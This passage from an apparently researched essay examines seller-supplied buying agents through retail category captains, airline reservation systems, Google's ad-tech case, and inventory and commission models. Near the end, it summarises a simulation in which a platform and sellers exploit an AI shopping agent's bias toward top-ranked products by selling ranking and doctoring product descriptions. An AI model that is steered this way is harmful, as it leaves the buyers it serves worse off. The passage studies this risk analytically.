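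Firewalls have a drawback, and its size depends on how the captain helps. Suppose a tub of yoghurt costs $1 to make, and a shop sells 100 fewer tubs for each dollar it adds to the price, reaching zero at $5. If the manufacturer and the shop each choose the markup that maximises their own profit, the manufacturer charges the shop $3 and the shop charges shoppers $4. They sell 100 tubs and earn $300 between them. A single firm making both decisions would charge $3, sell 200 tubs and earn $400. Shoppers and both firms can therefore gain from removing the double markup, as long as the firms agree on how to share the extra $100.

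A captain that sets retail prices can remove the double markup on its own goods. Zhu (2021) studied American yoghurt, where the captain is usually Dannon or Yoplait. The contracts are confidential, so Zhu inferred that the brand with the better shelf placement was the captain. In the published version, *Inference and Impact of Category Captaincy*, captains removed the double markup from their own products but left it on their competitors'. The captain's market share rose, and shoppers could still be about 5 per cent better off. This is a kind of steering, because the captain's goods become cheaper relative to its competitors', but shoppers pay less.

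Nijs, Misra and Hansen (2014), in *Outsourcing Retail Pricing to a Category Captain*, used an empirical model to simulate suppliers setting a retailer's prices with and without different firewalls. According to Viswanathan and colleagues' summary of the results, a captain who sets retail prices benefits society only if it may coordinate wholesale and retail prices across manufacturers and retailers, and firewalls that prevent this make the arrangement inefficient. Regulators are unlikely to welcome such coordination, because it is close to what antitrust law exists to stop. The result applies to captains who set prices, whereas many only advise on product range and shelving.

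Restricting information also affects the captain's goals. To maximise the category's profit, a captain would need to know what its rivals charge the retailer. Alan and colleagues explain that authorities discourage retailers from revealing this, so many retailers give their captains a sales target instead. A captain can meet that target by recommending price cuts that reduce the retailer's margin. In the case Alan and colleagues studied, prices fell about 9 per cent, but the study had no data on profit.

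### Conwood v. United States Tobacco

The best-documented abuse comes from the American market for moist snuff. United States Tobacco dominated the market and advised shops on the whole category, including the brands of its smaller rival Conwood. Its sales staff removed Conwood's display racks from shops, often without permission, and threw them away. The company also gave retailers misleading sales information to persuade them to stock more of its products and fewer of its competitors'. In 2000 a jury found that it had unlawfully monopolised the market and awarded Conwood $350 million, which antitrust law tripled to $1.05 billion. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2002.

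Only part of this conduct depended on being a captain. Any supplier whose staff visit shops can throw away a rack, but a retailer relies on its captain's figures because it has not done the analysis itself. The verdict does not separate the damage done by removing racks from the damage done by the figures, and Viswanathan and colleagues note that commentators have drawn quite different lessons from the case. Desrochers, Gundlach and Foer (2003), in *Analysis of Antitrust Challenges to Category Captain Arrangements*, accept that captains can benefit competition but treat such litigation as a sign of how they can also restrict it.

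The retailers had received the misleading figures, but a rival, Conwood, sued. Conwood could see that its racks were gone, whereas a seller has no comparable sign when an agent silently passes over its $425 offer.

### What restrained the captains

In the model of Viswanathan and colleagues, the retailer protects itself mainly by demanding to earn at least as much as it would by managing the category itself. Without this demand, the captain would remove all of its rival's products. A retailer can make such a demand because it sees its own profits and has managed the category before. The demand protects the retailer only up to that level of profit and does not directly benefit shoppers.

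The threat of dismissal probably matters too. Suppliers told Gooner and colleagues that they compete for the position and hold it only as long as the retailer is satisfied. A retailer might also ask a second supplier to check the captain's advice. The second supplier would have a reason to expose any bias, and perhaps to allege bias that isn't there. Neither the survey by Gooner and colleagues nor the model by Viswanathan and colleagues tests this. The model does suggest that the choice of captain matters, though the captain that was better for shoppers was worse for the retailer's profits.

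The retailer's own analysts are the most obvious check on a captain. Managers in the interviews thought that closer study of a category discouraged opportunism because it made suppliers easier to monitor. Yet Gooner and colleagues found that retailers with more resources of their own, which were less likely to rely on a captain, did not manage their categories any more intensively. For these retailers, the realistic alternative to a biased captain may have been a category that received little attention.

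## Earlier software that sellers supplied to buyers: airline terminals and automated ad bidding

A retailer can ignore advice from a category captain it distrusts, but a buyer can less easily ignore software that determines which options the buyer sees or that makes the purchase itself. Sellers supplied both kinds of software long before language models. US airlines gave travel agents the terminals they used to look up flights, and Google gives advertisers a program that bids for advertising space in auctions Google also runs.

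### How a flight reached the top of the screen

In the early 1980s, travel agents found and booked flights on terminals connected to computer reservation systems, each of which listed the flights of many airlines. American Airlines owned one system, Sabre, and United owned another, Apollo. GAO's *Impact of Computerized Reservation Systems*, a 1986 report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that until 1984 the systems listed their owners' flights first.

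One simple way to favour the system owner's flights is to penalise everyone else's. Suppose a traveller wants to leave at 9:00, and the system ranks flights by how many minutes they depart before or after that time. A competitor's 9:10 flight scores 10 and appears above the owner's 10:00 flight, which scores 60. If the system adds 60 to every competitor's score, the 9:10 flight scores 70 and falls below the owner's. The flight details on the screen are still accurate, and a travel agent who looks further down can still find the 9:10 flight.

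Many travel agents did not look further down the list, because a screen held only a few flights and a customer was often waiting on the telephone. The Department of Transportation (1997), which took over regulation of these systems, explained that agents were more likely to book a flight listed in a better position, so a biased display won bookings for the system's owner even when a competitor's flight suited the traveller better. This could happen even when the agent was entirely loyal to the traveller.

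In 1986, according to GAO, Sabre had 42 per cent of the market for reservation systems, while its owner, American, had 14.5 per cent of the airline market. A large share of what travel agents booked through Sabre was therefore presumably travel on American's competitors, and the booking records could show American which agencies sold those competitors' seats and on which routes. Other airlines alleged that the airlines that owned reservation systems were using this kind of information, and the regulator took the allegation seriously enough to write a rule about the data.

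### The 1984 rules and the owners' response

The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the economic regulator of American airlines, adopted its rules in August 1984, and they took effect that November. United challenged them in court and lost. As GAO summarises them, the rules required unbiased screens and made the owners share, at a reasonable cost, the data their systems generated. They also banned discrimination in booking fees, which airlines paid to the owner of a system when an agent booked their flights on it.

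American and United complied by charging every airline the same fee. Some airlines paid less as a result, but overall the fees rose by as much as 264 per cent at Apollo and 600 per cent at Sabre. The uniform fee still favoured the owners, because when a travel agent booked an American flight on Sabre, American in effect paid the fee to itself, whereas a competitor paid it to American. The fees replaced at least some of the revenue that the owners used to earn from biased screens.

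The airlines that owned the reservation systems also kept some of the extra bookings after the ban on bias. According to GAO, the Department of Transportation (1988) studied the five airline-owned systems and found that the owners were still earning substantial additional revenue from them. The department attributed this to a "halo effect", in which travel agencies gave more business to the airline that supplied their system, as part of a wider relationship that helped both. A neutral screen could not change that, because the favouritism now came from the travel agent using the software.

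Some differences also remained inside the software. Sabre and Apollo were each connected more closely to their owner's internal reservation system than to other airlines' systems. GAO said this might make looking up and booking the owner's flights easier and more reliable, and that such differences were harder to observe. The owners replied that the effect on bookings was minimal and that they were removing the differences. Sabre and Apollo together had 71 per cent of the market in 1988, so even a small effect might have been valuable to their owners.

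The regulator had to keep adding rules. An airline that owned a reservation system could, for example, have weakened a competing system by withholding its flights from it, since no travel agent wants a terminal that lacks a major airline. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group writing while the rules were in force, describes a requirement that owners supply their fares and schedules to every system to the same extent as to their own. In November 1997, thirteen years after the first rules, the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (1997) banned contract clauses that stopped airlines from choosing how fully to take part in a system.

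### Why the United States ended the rules and Europe did not

In its *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations; Statements of General Policy* (2002), the Department of Transportation proposed to keep most of the rules. Citing changes in airline distribution, it instead let most of them expire on 31 January 2004 and kept the ban on display bias for only six more months, so that airlines and agencies could prepare for full deregulation (Department of Transportation, 2004). It kept its power to act against anti-competitive conduct in individual cases.

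The two most relevant changes are that travellers could by then compare flights on the internet without an agent's terminal, and that American airlines had sold their controlling stakes in the systems. An independent Sabre had no flights of its own to favour, but it still had a reason to steer bookings, because it could have sold the top of the screen to whichever airline paid most.

The European Union revised its code of conduct instead of abolishing it. Regulation 80/2009 replaced a code from 1989, gave systems and airlines more freedom to negotiate fees, and kept the requirement of a neutral main display. It also kept special duties for "parent carriers" (airlines that own or control a system), which had to give competing systems the same flight information they gave their own. Several large European airlines still held stakes in Amadeus, the main European system, so the old conflict of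 interest remained in Europe, although it had disappeared in the United States.

### Buying one advertisement

Automated bidding gives the seller's software a larger role, because the advertiser never sees a list of options. The advertiser sets a budget and a goal, and the software decides what to buy and how much to bid. Google's version works through Google Ads (formerly AdWords), which can buy space on other companies' websites in auctions run by Google's ad exchange, AdX. Many of those websites use another Google product, DFP, to choose which ad to show. Google therefore supplies software to both the buyer and the seller and runs the market between them.

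A shop that earns $20 on each bicycle lamp before advertising costs might give AdWords a budget of $50 a day and a limit of $20 in advertising for each sale. When someone opens a page on a news site, DFP offers the advertising space for sale and AdX requests bids. AdWords estimates how likely this reader is to buy a lamp after seeing the advertisement. If the chance is 1 in 200, showing the advertisement is worth 10 cents to the shop ($20 ÷ 200); if it is 1 in 2,000, showing it is worth 1 cent. AdWords bids accordingly, and if it wins, the advertisement appears as the page loads.

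The shop could hardly do this itself. Suppose 10,000 people open the page, 1,000 of them likely buyers, and each view costs 4 cents. If the shop had to bid the same amount for everyone, it could either bid too little and get no views, or buy every view for $400 and expect 9.5 sales worth a total of $190, a loss of $210. AdWords buys only the 1,000 views from likely buyers, for $40, and the shop can expect five sales worth a total of $100, a gain of $60.

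This is the main reason to accept the seller's software, and it depends on information about readers that the shop lacks. It is harder to say how much advertisers gain in practice. Google's head of regulatory affairs, quoted in Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026), said that the company's tools help small businesses find customers and grow, but Google would say this whether or not it were true. Advertisers spend a great deal through AdWords and would presumably spend less if it did badly, but they may have few good alternatives, and they often judge its success by figures that Google reports.

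The difficulty comes when the same view is for sale on more than one exchange. Suppose the news site wants 3.6 cents for it. A competing exchange that keeps 10 per cent of the price can sell it for 4 cents, while AdX, if it keeps 20 per cent, must charge 4.5 cents. If AdWords bids only through AdX, it pays $45 for the 1,000 good views instead of $40. The shop still gets five sales at an advertising cost of $9 each, far below its limit of $20, so it has no more reason to complain than the user whose agent paid $450 for a $425 item.

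### What the courts have found

The fees in that example are invented, but the restriction on where AdWords bid was central to a real case. The US government and 17 states sued Google in 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers (such as DFP) and ad exchanges (such as AdX) for display advertising on the open web. She also found that Google had unlawfully tied DFP and AdX together.

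Advertisers' money helped make the tie effective. In a passage the Department of Justice later quoted in court, the judge found that Google knew how attractive its advertisers were to publishers. Its employees understood that limiting access to AdWords bids compelled publishers to use AdX and DFP. The software advertisers used to buy ads thus helped strengthen Google's position as a seller. This is close to self-preferencing by a seller-supplied agent, though it concerned which exchange the software used rather than which product it bought.

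Other findings concerned the auctions themselves. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026), a critical account of the case, lists First Look, Last Look and Unified Pricing Rules among the policies that helped Google and hurt its competitors. First Look gave AdX a chance to buy space before other exchanges could bid, and Last Look let it see the best competing bid before making its own. Unified Pricing Rules stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for other bidders.

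The ruling does not establish that AdWords made advertisers worse off. The government also alleged that Google had a monopoly over the networks through which advertisers buy open-web display space, but that claim failed. The judge, as quoted by the Department of Justice, listed those harmed by Google as publishers, the competitive process and "ultimately, consumers of information on the open web". The Department of Justice (2026) has since said that discriminatory bidding by AdWords harms advertisers as well as publishers, but this is the winning plaintiff's description of a promise Google made, and the court may not have found the same.

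In a separate case about Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had used its monopoly to charge more for text advertisements beside search results than it could have in a competitive market. That ruling is about prices and does not show that the bidding software chose badly. But advertisers may find it hard to tell higher prices from bad bidding, because software that pursues a target cost per sale will absorb a modest price rise without the advertiser having to approve it.

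### The remedies in the advertising case

The government wanted Google to sell AdX. The Department of Justice (2025) argued that the problem stemmed from Google controlling DFP, AdX and AdWords together, so an order that only banned the old conduct would leave Google's reason for it in place. Google replied that carefully drafted rules would be enough. It pointed out that the government's own lead economist had agreed under questioning from the judge, provided the rules were well made and enforced.

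On 2 September 2026 Judge Brinkema declined to make Google sell AdX. Her two-page order also rejected publishing the code by which DFP makes its final choice and a possible later sale of the rest of DFP, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports that she called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed". According to Montoya's summary of the full opinion, Brinkema thought a sale was too complex, noted that no buyer had committed itself, and considered that AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway.

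Google must instead change how its products work. Publishers that use DFP will no longer have to use AdX to reach AdWords advertisers, and DFP must work with other exchanges as it does with AdX. Google must send AdX's bids to competing ad servers in real time and explain how its auctions work. It had already conceded many of these changes. It had offered to share AdX's bids, drop Unified Pricing Rules and promise not to use First Look or Last Look, which it said it had abandoned years earlier.

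For advertisers, the most important term bans AdWords from discriminating in favour of Google's own exchange and ad server. Montoya reports an exception for cases where advertisers instruct AdWords to do so to meet their return-on-investment goals. The lamp shop has stated only a goal, and AdWords decides how to meet it. If that counts as an instruction, Google could defend almost any choice of exchange as an attempt to meet the goal. The exception is harmless if it applies only when the advertiser names AdX.

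A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will supervise Google for six years; the government had asked for fifteen. The orders on sharing data and working with competitors' products do not cover DV360, the tool large advertisers use to buy ads. Montoya also regrets that the judge rejected nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation. The Justice Department called the ruling a significant victory, while Axios called it a massive win for Google.

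The final terms were still open after the September ruling. The two sides had 30 days to submit a joint final judgment, according to Rijo (2026) in *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes*. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department kept open the option of appealing against the refusal to order a sale. Google had sought to appeal against the 2025 ruling. Drafting matters a good deal in such judgments. Mehta began the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which settled the terms of the search case, with the saying that "the devil is in the details".

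European regulators viewed the same conduct differently. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission thinks only selling part of Google's services would solve the problem.

### Checking a screen and checking a bid

A ban on display bias is fairly easy to enforce because anyone with a terminal can check for bias. A competing airline can search for a 9:00 flight, see whether its 9:10 departure is listed first, and repeat the search the next day. A lamp shop that buys ads through AdWords has no equivalent test. It sees the ads it bought and what they cost, but not the auctions AdWords skipped or the price on another exchange. It also cannot repeat an auction, because the reader has left the page. The Justice Department made a similar point when it argued that opaque digital markets are hard to monitor.

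The contrast is only partial. Nobody could see the better connections behind Sabre and Apollo, or the halo effect, by looking at a list of flights. A monitor with full access to Google's records could also learn more than someone watching a terminal, since the records could cover every bid. But the buyer's protection would then depend on the monitor's access and skill, and under the ruling it would last six years.

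The airlines' response to the 1984 rules supports the case for separating ownership. They obeyed the ban on bias but found other ways to profit from the systems, as one would expect of firms whose interests had not changed. According to Montoya, the government offered evidence that Google also replaced each tactic it gave up with a new one, but the judge gave this little weight and held that courts do not order sales to obtain "certainty" about a company's future incentives. The airlines eventually sold their systems, but by then the internet had made travellers less dependent on the terminals, so nobody can say how much good a forced sale in 1984 would have done.

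A sale of AdX would also have helped advertisers less than one might expect from the argument over it. Google would have kept AdWords, which also buys advertisements on Google's search pages and on YouTube. Google would no longer have had a reason to make the lamp shop's software favor one exchange, but it would still have owned that software and sold much of the space the software buys. Whether such a company gains by bidding badly for its customers is a question for formal models. To give the shop an independent agent, the court would have had to separate AdWords from the businesses that sell the space.

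Access to data has mostly helped other sellers. The 1984 rules let airlines obtain booking data from their competitors' systems, which reduced the owner's advantage over them but did not show travellers which flights they had missed. The orders against Google direct much of the new information to publishers, exchanges and other ad technology firms. Some of these firms have an interest in exposing favouritism. PubMatic, for example, wants a share of advertisers' budgets, and its head welcomed the ruling on the ground that those budgets should go wherever they work best. The lamp shop would need a record of the views AdWords could have bought elsewhere, and what they would have cost, to judge AdWords for itself.

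## Formal models of purchases decided by the seller

Whether Google gains by bidding badly for the lamp shop depends on how the shop pays for its advertisements, and something similar is true of any seller that buys on a customer's behalf. Economists study these arrangements with small formal models in which each side does whatever earns it the most money. The easiest to follow are about inventory.

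### A stocking problem

A shop sells next year's calendars for $10. It buys them for $6 from a supplier that makes them for $2, and calendars left over in January are worthless. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and the calendars must arrive before anyone knows the demand. This is a version of the newsvendor problem, which Sainathan and Groenevelt's *Vendor Managed Inventory Contracts* uses to compare contracts when the retailer chooses the quantity and when the supplier does.

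Suppose the shop stocks Q calendars. Demand falls short of Q with probability Q/100, and the average shortfall is then Q/2, so:

expected leftovers = Q/100 × Q/2 = Q²/200

expected sales = Q − Q²/200

If the shop decides, it keeps ordering calendars as long as $10 times the chance of selling the next one exceeds the $6 it costs. Once the shop has ordered Q calendars, that chance is 1 − Q/100, so it stops at 40. It expects to sell 32 and have 8 left over. The sales would bring in $320 and the order costs $240, for an expected profit of $80. The supplier makes $4 on each of the 40 calendars, or $160.

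An order of 40 is too small to maximize the two firms' joint profit. A calendar costs $2 to make, so their joint profit rises until the chance of selling one more falls to 20 per cent, which happens at 80. The shop orders only 40 because it pays three times the production cost and bears the whole loss on leftovers.

If the supplier decides how many calendars to ship and the shop still pays on delivery, the supplier makes $4 on every calendar, sold or unsold, and has no reason to stop shipping. Even if it stops at 100, the most that customers could want, it makes $400, while the shop pays $600, sells 50 calendars on average for $500, and loses $100.

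Under consignment, the supplier receives $6 only when a calendar sells. It ships calendars until $6 times the chance that the last one sells equals the $2 production cost, which happens at about 67 calendars. Expected sales are about 44, so on average the shop makes about $178 and the supplier about $133.

Finally, suppose the shop pays on delivery but the supplier must pay it $5 for each calendar left over. Shipping one more calendar earns the supplier $4 and costs it $5 times the chance that the calendar goes unsold, Q/100. The two are equal at 80, so the supplier ships 80 calendars. It makes $320 on the shipment and expects to pay the shop $160 for 32 leftovers. The shop expects $480 from sales, which covers its bill, so its expected profit is the $160 from the supplier.

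| Who decides | Terms | Calendars | Shop's profit | Supplier's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Payment on delivery | 40 | $80 | $160 | $240 |
| Supplier | Payment on delivery | 100 | −$100 | $400 | $300 |
| Supplier | Consignment | 67 | $178 | $133 | $311 |
| Supplier | Payment on delivery, $5 back per leftover | 80 | $160 | $160 | $320 |

The supplier decides in three of these cases, and the shop's result in those three ranges from a loss of $100 to a gain of $178. The result depends as much on who bears the loss on unsold goods as on who decides.

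The two firms' combined profit is a poor guide to how the buyer fares. They make more together when the supplier overstocks the shop ($300) than when the shop orders for itself ($240). And the shop would prefer consignment to the contract with the highest combined profit, which is presumably one reason Wal-Mart used its bargaining power to get something close to consignment.

### Contracts that work whoever decides

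The $5 payment gives each firm exactly half of the joint profit at any stock level, so both want the level at which joint profit is highest. If the shop took the decision back, it too would choose 80. Sainathan and Groenevelt prove more generally that a payment for unsold goods that leads the retailer to order the best quantity also leads the supplier to ship it.

The right payment follows from the prices:

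payment = retail price × (wholesale price − production cost) ÷ (retail price − production cost)

In this example, the formula gives 10 × 4 ÷ 8 = 5. It needs no forecast of demand, which helps a shop whose supplier forecasts better than it does. It does need the supplier's production cost, which Sainathan and Groenevelt assume both firms know, but a real supplier has good reason to keep that cost secret.

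A payment below $4 would not restrain the supplier, because the supplier makes $4 on each calendar it ships. A payment of $6 is a full refund and, like consignment, leads the supplier to stop at 67. By this reasoning, the sample contract for European grocers, which set no charge for exceeding the maximum stock, left out the term that matters most when a supplier is paid on delivery.

The buyer may get a small share of the profit even when the supplier ships the right quantity. With a wholesale price of $8 and a payment of $7.50, the supplier would still ship 80 calendars, but it would make $240 and the shop would make only $80, the same as when the shop ordered for itself at $6.

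Some contracts that work well when the retailer chooses the order quantity fail when the supplier chooses it. For example, a supplier may pay the retailer a rebate on every sale above a threshold, which encourages the retailer to order more. If the supplier controls the quantity under the same contract, it will ship without limit, because it can bill for every unit it ships but owes rebates only on units sold, which demand limits. A retailer that keeps its old contract after handing over its ordering may therefore have less protection than it thinks.

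Sainathan and Groenevelt give a real case of each kind of failure. In the early 1990s Bausch & Lomb kept sending sunglasses to distributors and retailers to meet its sales targets, until by 1994 they held almost nine months' stock. The company had to take back the excess and was investigated by the Securities and Exchange Commission. It had no formal VMI programme, but it chose the quantities and dates itself, so its case is closer to the 100 calendars than the channel stuffing at Elanco or PSI is. Spartan Stores, a grocery wholesaler in Michigan, ended its VMI programme after stocks in the shops fell, especially during promotions. Sainathan and Groenevelt hypothesise that a consignment clause made suppliers cautious.

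Their model shows how that could happen. At a wholesale price of $4, a supplier selling on consignment would ship 50 calendars, while a shop paying on delivery would order 60. Consignment leads to more stock than the retailer would order only when the supplier's margin is large enough, which in this example means a wholesale price above about $4.47.

### Rival brands and a better-informed shop

Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *Retailer- vs. Vendor-Managed Inventory and Brand Competition*, consider a shop with competing brands, where some customers who find their favourite missing buy another. If the shop makes $4 on either of two brands and half of the disappointed customers switch, it loses an average of only $2 per disappointed customer, while the maker of the missing brand loses its entire margin. If the makers choose the stock, as they do under vendor-managed inventory (VMI), each will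 hold more, both to keep its own customers and to gain those whose brand has run out. Mishra and Raghunathan conclude that VMI makes the brands compete harder and that the shop benefits.

This does not always hold. Kim (2008), in *Revisiting "Retailer- vs. Vendor-Managed Inventory and Brand Competition"*, shows that, depending on profit margins, manufacturers may stock less than the retailer would have, and the retailer may lose from VMI. In numerical examples, competition between the brands had little effect, and the retailer gained mainly because the manufacturers took over the cost of holding stock. *Contracting in a supply chain with stochastic demand and substitute products* finds that VMI works better when the manufacturer's own efforts drive demand and customers rarely switch brands. When many customers switch, VMI can leave the two firms together worse off than if the retailer decided,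 because the manufacturer counts every customer it keeps from a rival as a gain, even though the retailer would have made that sale anyway.

Sometimes the buyer knows more than the seller. In *A Mechanism Design Approach to Vendor Managed Inventory*, Kadiyala, Özer and Bensoussan study a retailer that knows things about local demand that its sales figures don't show. If the retailer shared this information, the supplier would have no reason to believe it. For example, a shop that sells calendars on consignment makes $4 on each sale and loses nothing on leftovers, so it would report strong demand whatever it expected.

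Their solution, "learn and screen", has the supplier watch sales for several periods and choose when to make the retailer reveal what it knows. Screening generally means offering a choice of terms. For example, only a retailer that expects to sell extra stock would accept a higher fee for it. The supplier gains significantly in their model, and the cases where both firms do are mainly those in which the retailer is powerful and the supplier knows relatively little about the customers. The $5 payment deals with the same problem more simply, since a shop that bears half of any loss has no motive to exaggerate.

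Firms can also divide the decision. In *Vendor-managed inventory and the effect of channel power* (Bichescu and Fry, 2009), the supplier chooses the size of each order and the retailer chooses the stock level that triggers it. The firms' combined savings were largest when one had more power than the other, but neither had an incentive to take the lead.

### Advice that sellers pay for

The standard model of steering predates AI agents. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011) presented it in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, with financial advisers and doctors in mind. The players are two sellers, an adviser and a customer. The sellers set their commissions, then their prices. The adviser recommends one product, and the customer decides whether to buy it.

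One product suits the customer better, and only the adviser has any information about which. The key assumption is that the adviser also cares about getting this right, because of a possible fine, the loss of future business or simple conscience. If q is the probability the adviser gives to A being the better match, f the commission each seller pays and w what a bad match costs the adviser, then it recommends A whenever q is at least

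q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) ÷ 2w

Suppose A pays a commission of $22.50, as one seller did on a $450 item, and a bad match costs the agent's provider $45. If B pays nothing, q* is 0.25, so the agent recommends A even when it thinks B is nearly three times as likely to suit the customer. If B pays $21.25, q* is 0.49 and the advice is almost unbiased. If B pays nothing and a bad match costs the provider $22.50 or less, the agent recommends A regardless of which it thinks is the better match.

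When the two products cost the same to make, the sellers have equal reason to pay commissions, which cancel out in equilibrium. The advice is then unbiased even if the commissions are secret and the adviser hardly cares about the customer. When one product is cheaper to make, its seller can afford a higher commission and sells more. Up to a point this is efficient, since a slightly worse match can be worth it if the product costs much less to make.

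Disclosure lowers both commissions, because customers who see a high commission trust the recommendation less and will pay less for the product. The lower-cost producer's commission falls more. This helps if that producer was selling too much, which happens when the adviser cares little about whether the product suits the customer, but does harm if the adviser cares a great deal and the producer was selling too little. Inderst and Ottaviani also find that disclosure weakens the adviser's incentive to become better informed, because sellers pass on less of the value of better advice through their commissions.

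"Worse" here means lower total efficiency. Each seller in the model charges exactly what its product is worth, on average, to a customer who has received the recommendation, so the customer gains nothing on average, with or without disclosure. The model therefore gives a reason to doubt that disclosure always makes markets more efficient, but it provides very little evidence about whether disclosure protects buyers.

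### Bidding software from the auctioneer

*Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) comes closest to the lamp shop's situation. Mehta and Perlroth both worked at Google, which has an obvious interest in the answer. The paper models an advertiser and an auctioneer that also runs the advertiser's bidding software. The auctioneer announces a reserve price, the least it will accept. The advertiser then gives the software either a maximum price per sale or a target for the average price per sale. The key assumption is that the auctioneer, after seeing this instruction, is free to change the reserve price before the auction runs.

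Suppose the lamp shop earns $20 on each lamp before advertising, and advertisements could bring it 100 sales at costs spread evenly from nothing to $20. In an honest auction, it could state a maximum of $20, pay an average of $10 per sale, and keep $1,000. But an auctioneer that sees this maximum can raise the reserve price to $20 and take all of the shop's profit. If the shop expects this, it does best to state a maximum of $10. It then gets 50 sales at $10 each, and the shop and the auctioneer each make $500.

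If the shop instead sets a target average of $10, the auctioneer collects $10 per sale whatever reserve price it chooses, so it can earn more only by delivering more sales. It sets the reserve price to zero, and the software buys all 100. The shop and the auctioneer each make $1,000. Mehta and Perlroth prove that an advertiser who distrusts the auctioneer always does better with a target than with a maximum. In their one-advertiser model the auctioneer usually gains too, though they construct a case in which it doesn't.

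So a seller that bids for its customer does not necessarily gain by bidding badly. But this result depends on the customer choosing the right target. If the shop set its target at the full $20 it earns on a lamp, and more expensive sales were available, the software would keep buying until the average cost per sale reached $20. Some of those sales would cost more than $20, and the shop would make nothing overall. The model also leaves out the conduct at issue in the Google case, because the auctioneer in the model has no competing exchange to avoid.

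### A platform, its sellers and a biased agent

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* models a platform, six sellers and an AI agent that shops for consumers. In each of 20,000 rounds, the platform decides how much its ranking depends on sellers' bids rather than on quality, which products get badges, and whether to show a decoy. At the same time, the sellers choose their bids and how heavily to doctor their product descriptions. The agent then picks a product. The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error. Each keeps a running score of what its past choices earned and mostly repeats the best ones.

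The simulation's key assumption is that the agent has fixed biases, taken from tests of real models. Being ranked first adds 1.30 to a product's score, while differences in quality and price together account for only about 0.15.

The buyer's gain, measured as quality minus price, averages 0.303 when the platform ranks by quality and the sellers do nothing to influence the agent. It falls 27.0 per cent when only the platform learns. When only the sellers learn, it rises 9.6 per cent, because better products earn higher margins and their sellers can spend more on descriptions. When both learn, it falls 37.1 per cent, compared with the 17.4 per cent loss that would result from adding the separate effects. Once bids determine the ranking, the worst seller can both buy a place at the top and manipulate its description, and its share of sales rises from 5.5 to 18.6 per cent. The platform and the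 sellers never communicate, so a competition authority would find no agreement between them.

Human checking helps only partly, since consumers who overrode half of the agent's choices still lost 15.1 per cent. Using an agent without biases almost eliminated the extra harm from joint learning in the simulation, but such an agent would leave buyers worse off under the paper's weights for quality and price. If it considered only those two factors, it would choose almost at random among the six products and leave the buyer with about 0.14, less than the 0.191 that remains after the platform and sellers have exploited the biased agent. The biased agent does well at the start only because it trusts the ranking and the ranking is honest. Real agents presumably respond more strongly to quality, so their losses may differ in size from the simulated ones. Prices are also fixed in the simulation, so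 sellers cannot compete by cutting them.

### An honest agent from a platform

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) is mainly about prices. The model has a platform, three firms selling products of high, middle and low quality, and consumers who differ in how much they will pay for quality. The platform chooses two products to host, earning commission only on those, and chooses whether to provide an assistant or an agent. The firms then set their prices. The assistant shows each consumer the two products that suit them best, whether or not the platform hosts them, and lets the consumer choose. The agent picks the best product, and the consumer only approves the purchase.

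One key assumption is that the AI knows how much each consumer values quality and ranks products honestly, ignoring the platform's commission. The other is that consumers comparing two products give too much weight to price or quality, whichever differs more in percentage terms.

An honest assistant can still leave a buyer worse off. Suppose the three products are worth $100, $70 and $30 to a buyer, who counts only 60 per cent of that worth when price stands out. The prices used here are illustrative, not the ones the firms would settle on in the model. Without AI, the buyer compares the best product at $50 with the worst at $10. The best seems to offer a gain of $60 − $50 = $10 and the worst $18 − $10 = $8, so the buyer chooses the best and actually gains $50. With the assistant, the price of the best product falls to $48, and the middle one appears beside it at $28. The best now seems to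 offer $12 and the middle one $14, so the buyer switches and gains only $42. The buyer is $8 worse off even though the assistant listed the best product, ranked it correctly and brought its price down. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox, though consumers as a group may still gain.

The agent avoids this mistake by choosing the $48 product. But firms that know an agent will fully account for quality can charge more for it, so higher prices may leave some buyers worse off. Where the model's result is clear, the platform earns at least as much with the agent as with the assistant, and earns the most by hosting the high- and middle-quality products. Compared with the platform's best arrangement without AI, this can leave the platform and consumers both better off, both worse off, or one better off and the other worse off.

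The model therefore describes what could go wrong when the agent is loyal. A platform that earned commission on only two of three products would have an obvious reason to omit the third from the list, but Guo and colleagues leave that possibility for later work.

### Which assumptions hold for a consumer

Repeated dealing protects the buyer in several of these models. Inderst and Ottaviani show that an adviser who would lose future commissions after a bad recommendation has a reason to give good ones. Mehta and Perlroth accept that an advertiser who deals with the auctioneer repeatedly can experiment and check its conduct, and that outside audits could also check it. A consumer may also use the same shopping agent every week. But the adviser's penalty depends on everyone eventually learning whether the product suited the customer, and the user who paid $450 would learn nothing by buying again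 next week. Repetition should protect buyers of groceries, whose prices people remember, better than buyers of a phonograph.

Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* quotes the view that disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation does not matter. By that reasoning, the efficiency argument against disclosure is weakest for agents whose mistakes nobody notices. However, disclosure works in the model only because customers draw the right conclusion from the commissions they see, and buyers who delegate their shopping to save time may not do so.

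The buyer's freedom to leave is worth only as much as the next best option. The calendar shop would reject a contract that lost it $100, but it might accept any contract that paid more than the $80 it could make by ordering for itself. Customers in the commission model end up with no gain because their only alternative is not to buy. A consumer with a platform's agent could instead shop unaided or bring another agent, which the platform may block. Shahidi and colleagues also expect platforms' agents to be less portable and to encourage lock-in, but they note that fear of disloyal agents could reduce demand for them, which would give a platform some reason to keep its agents loyal. That restraint is limited by buyers' ability to tell which agents are disloyal.

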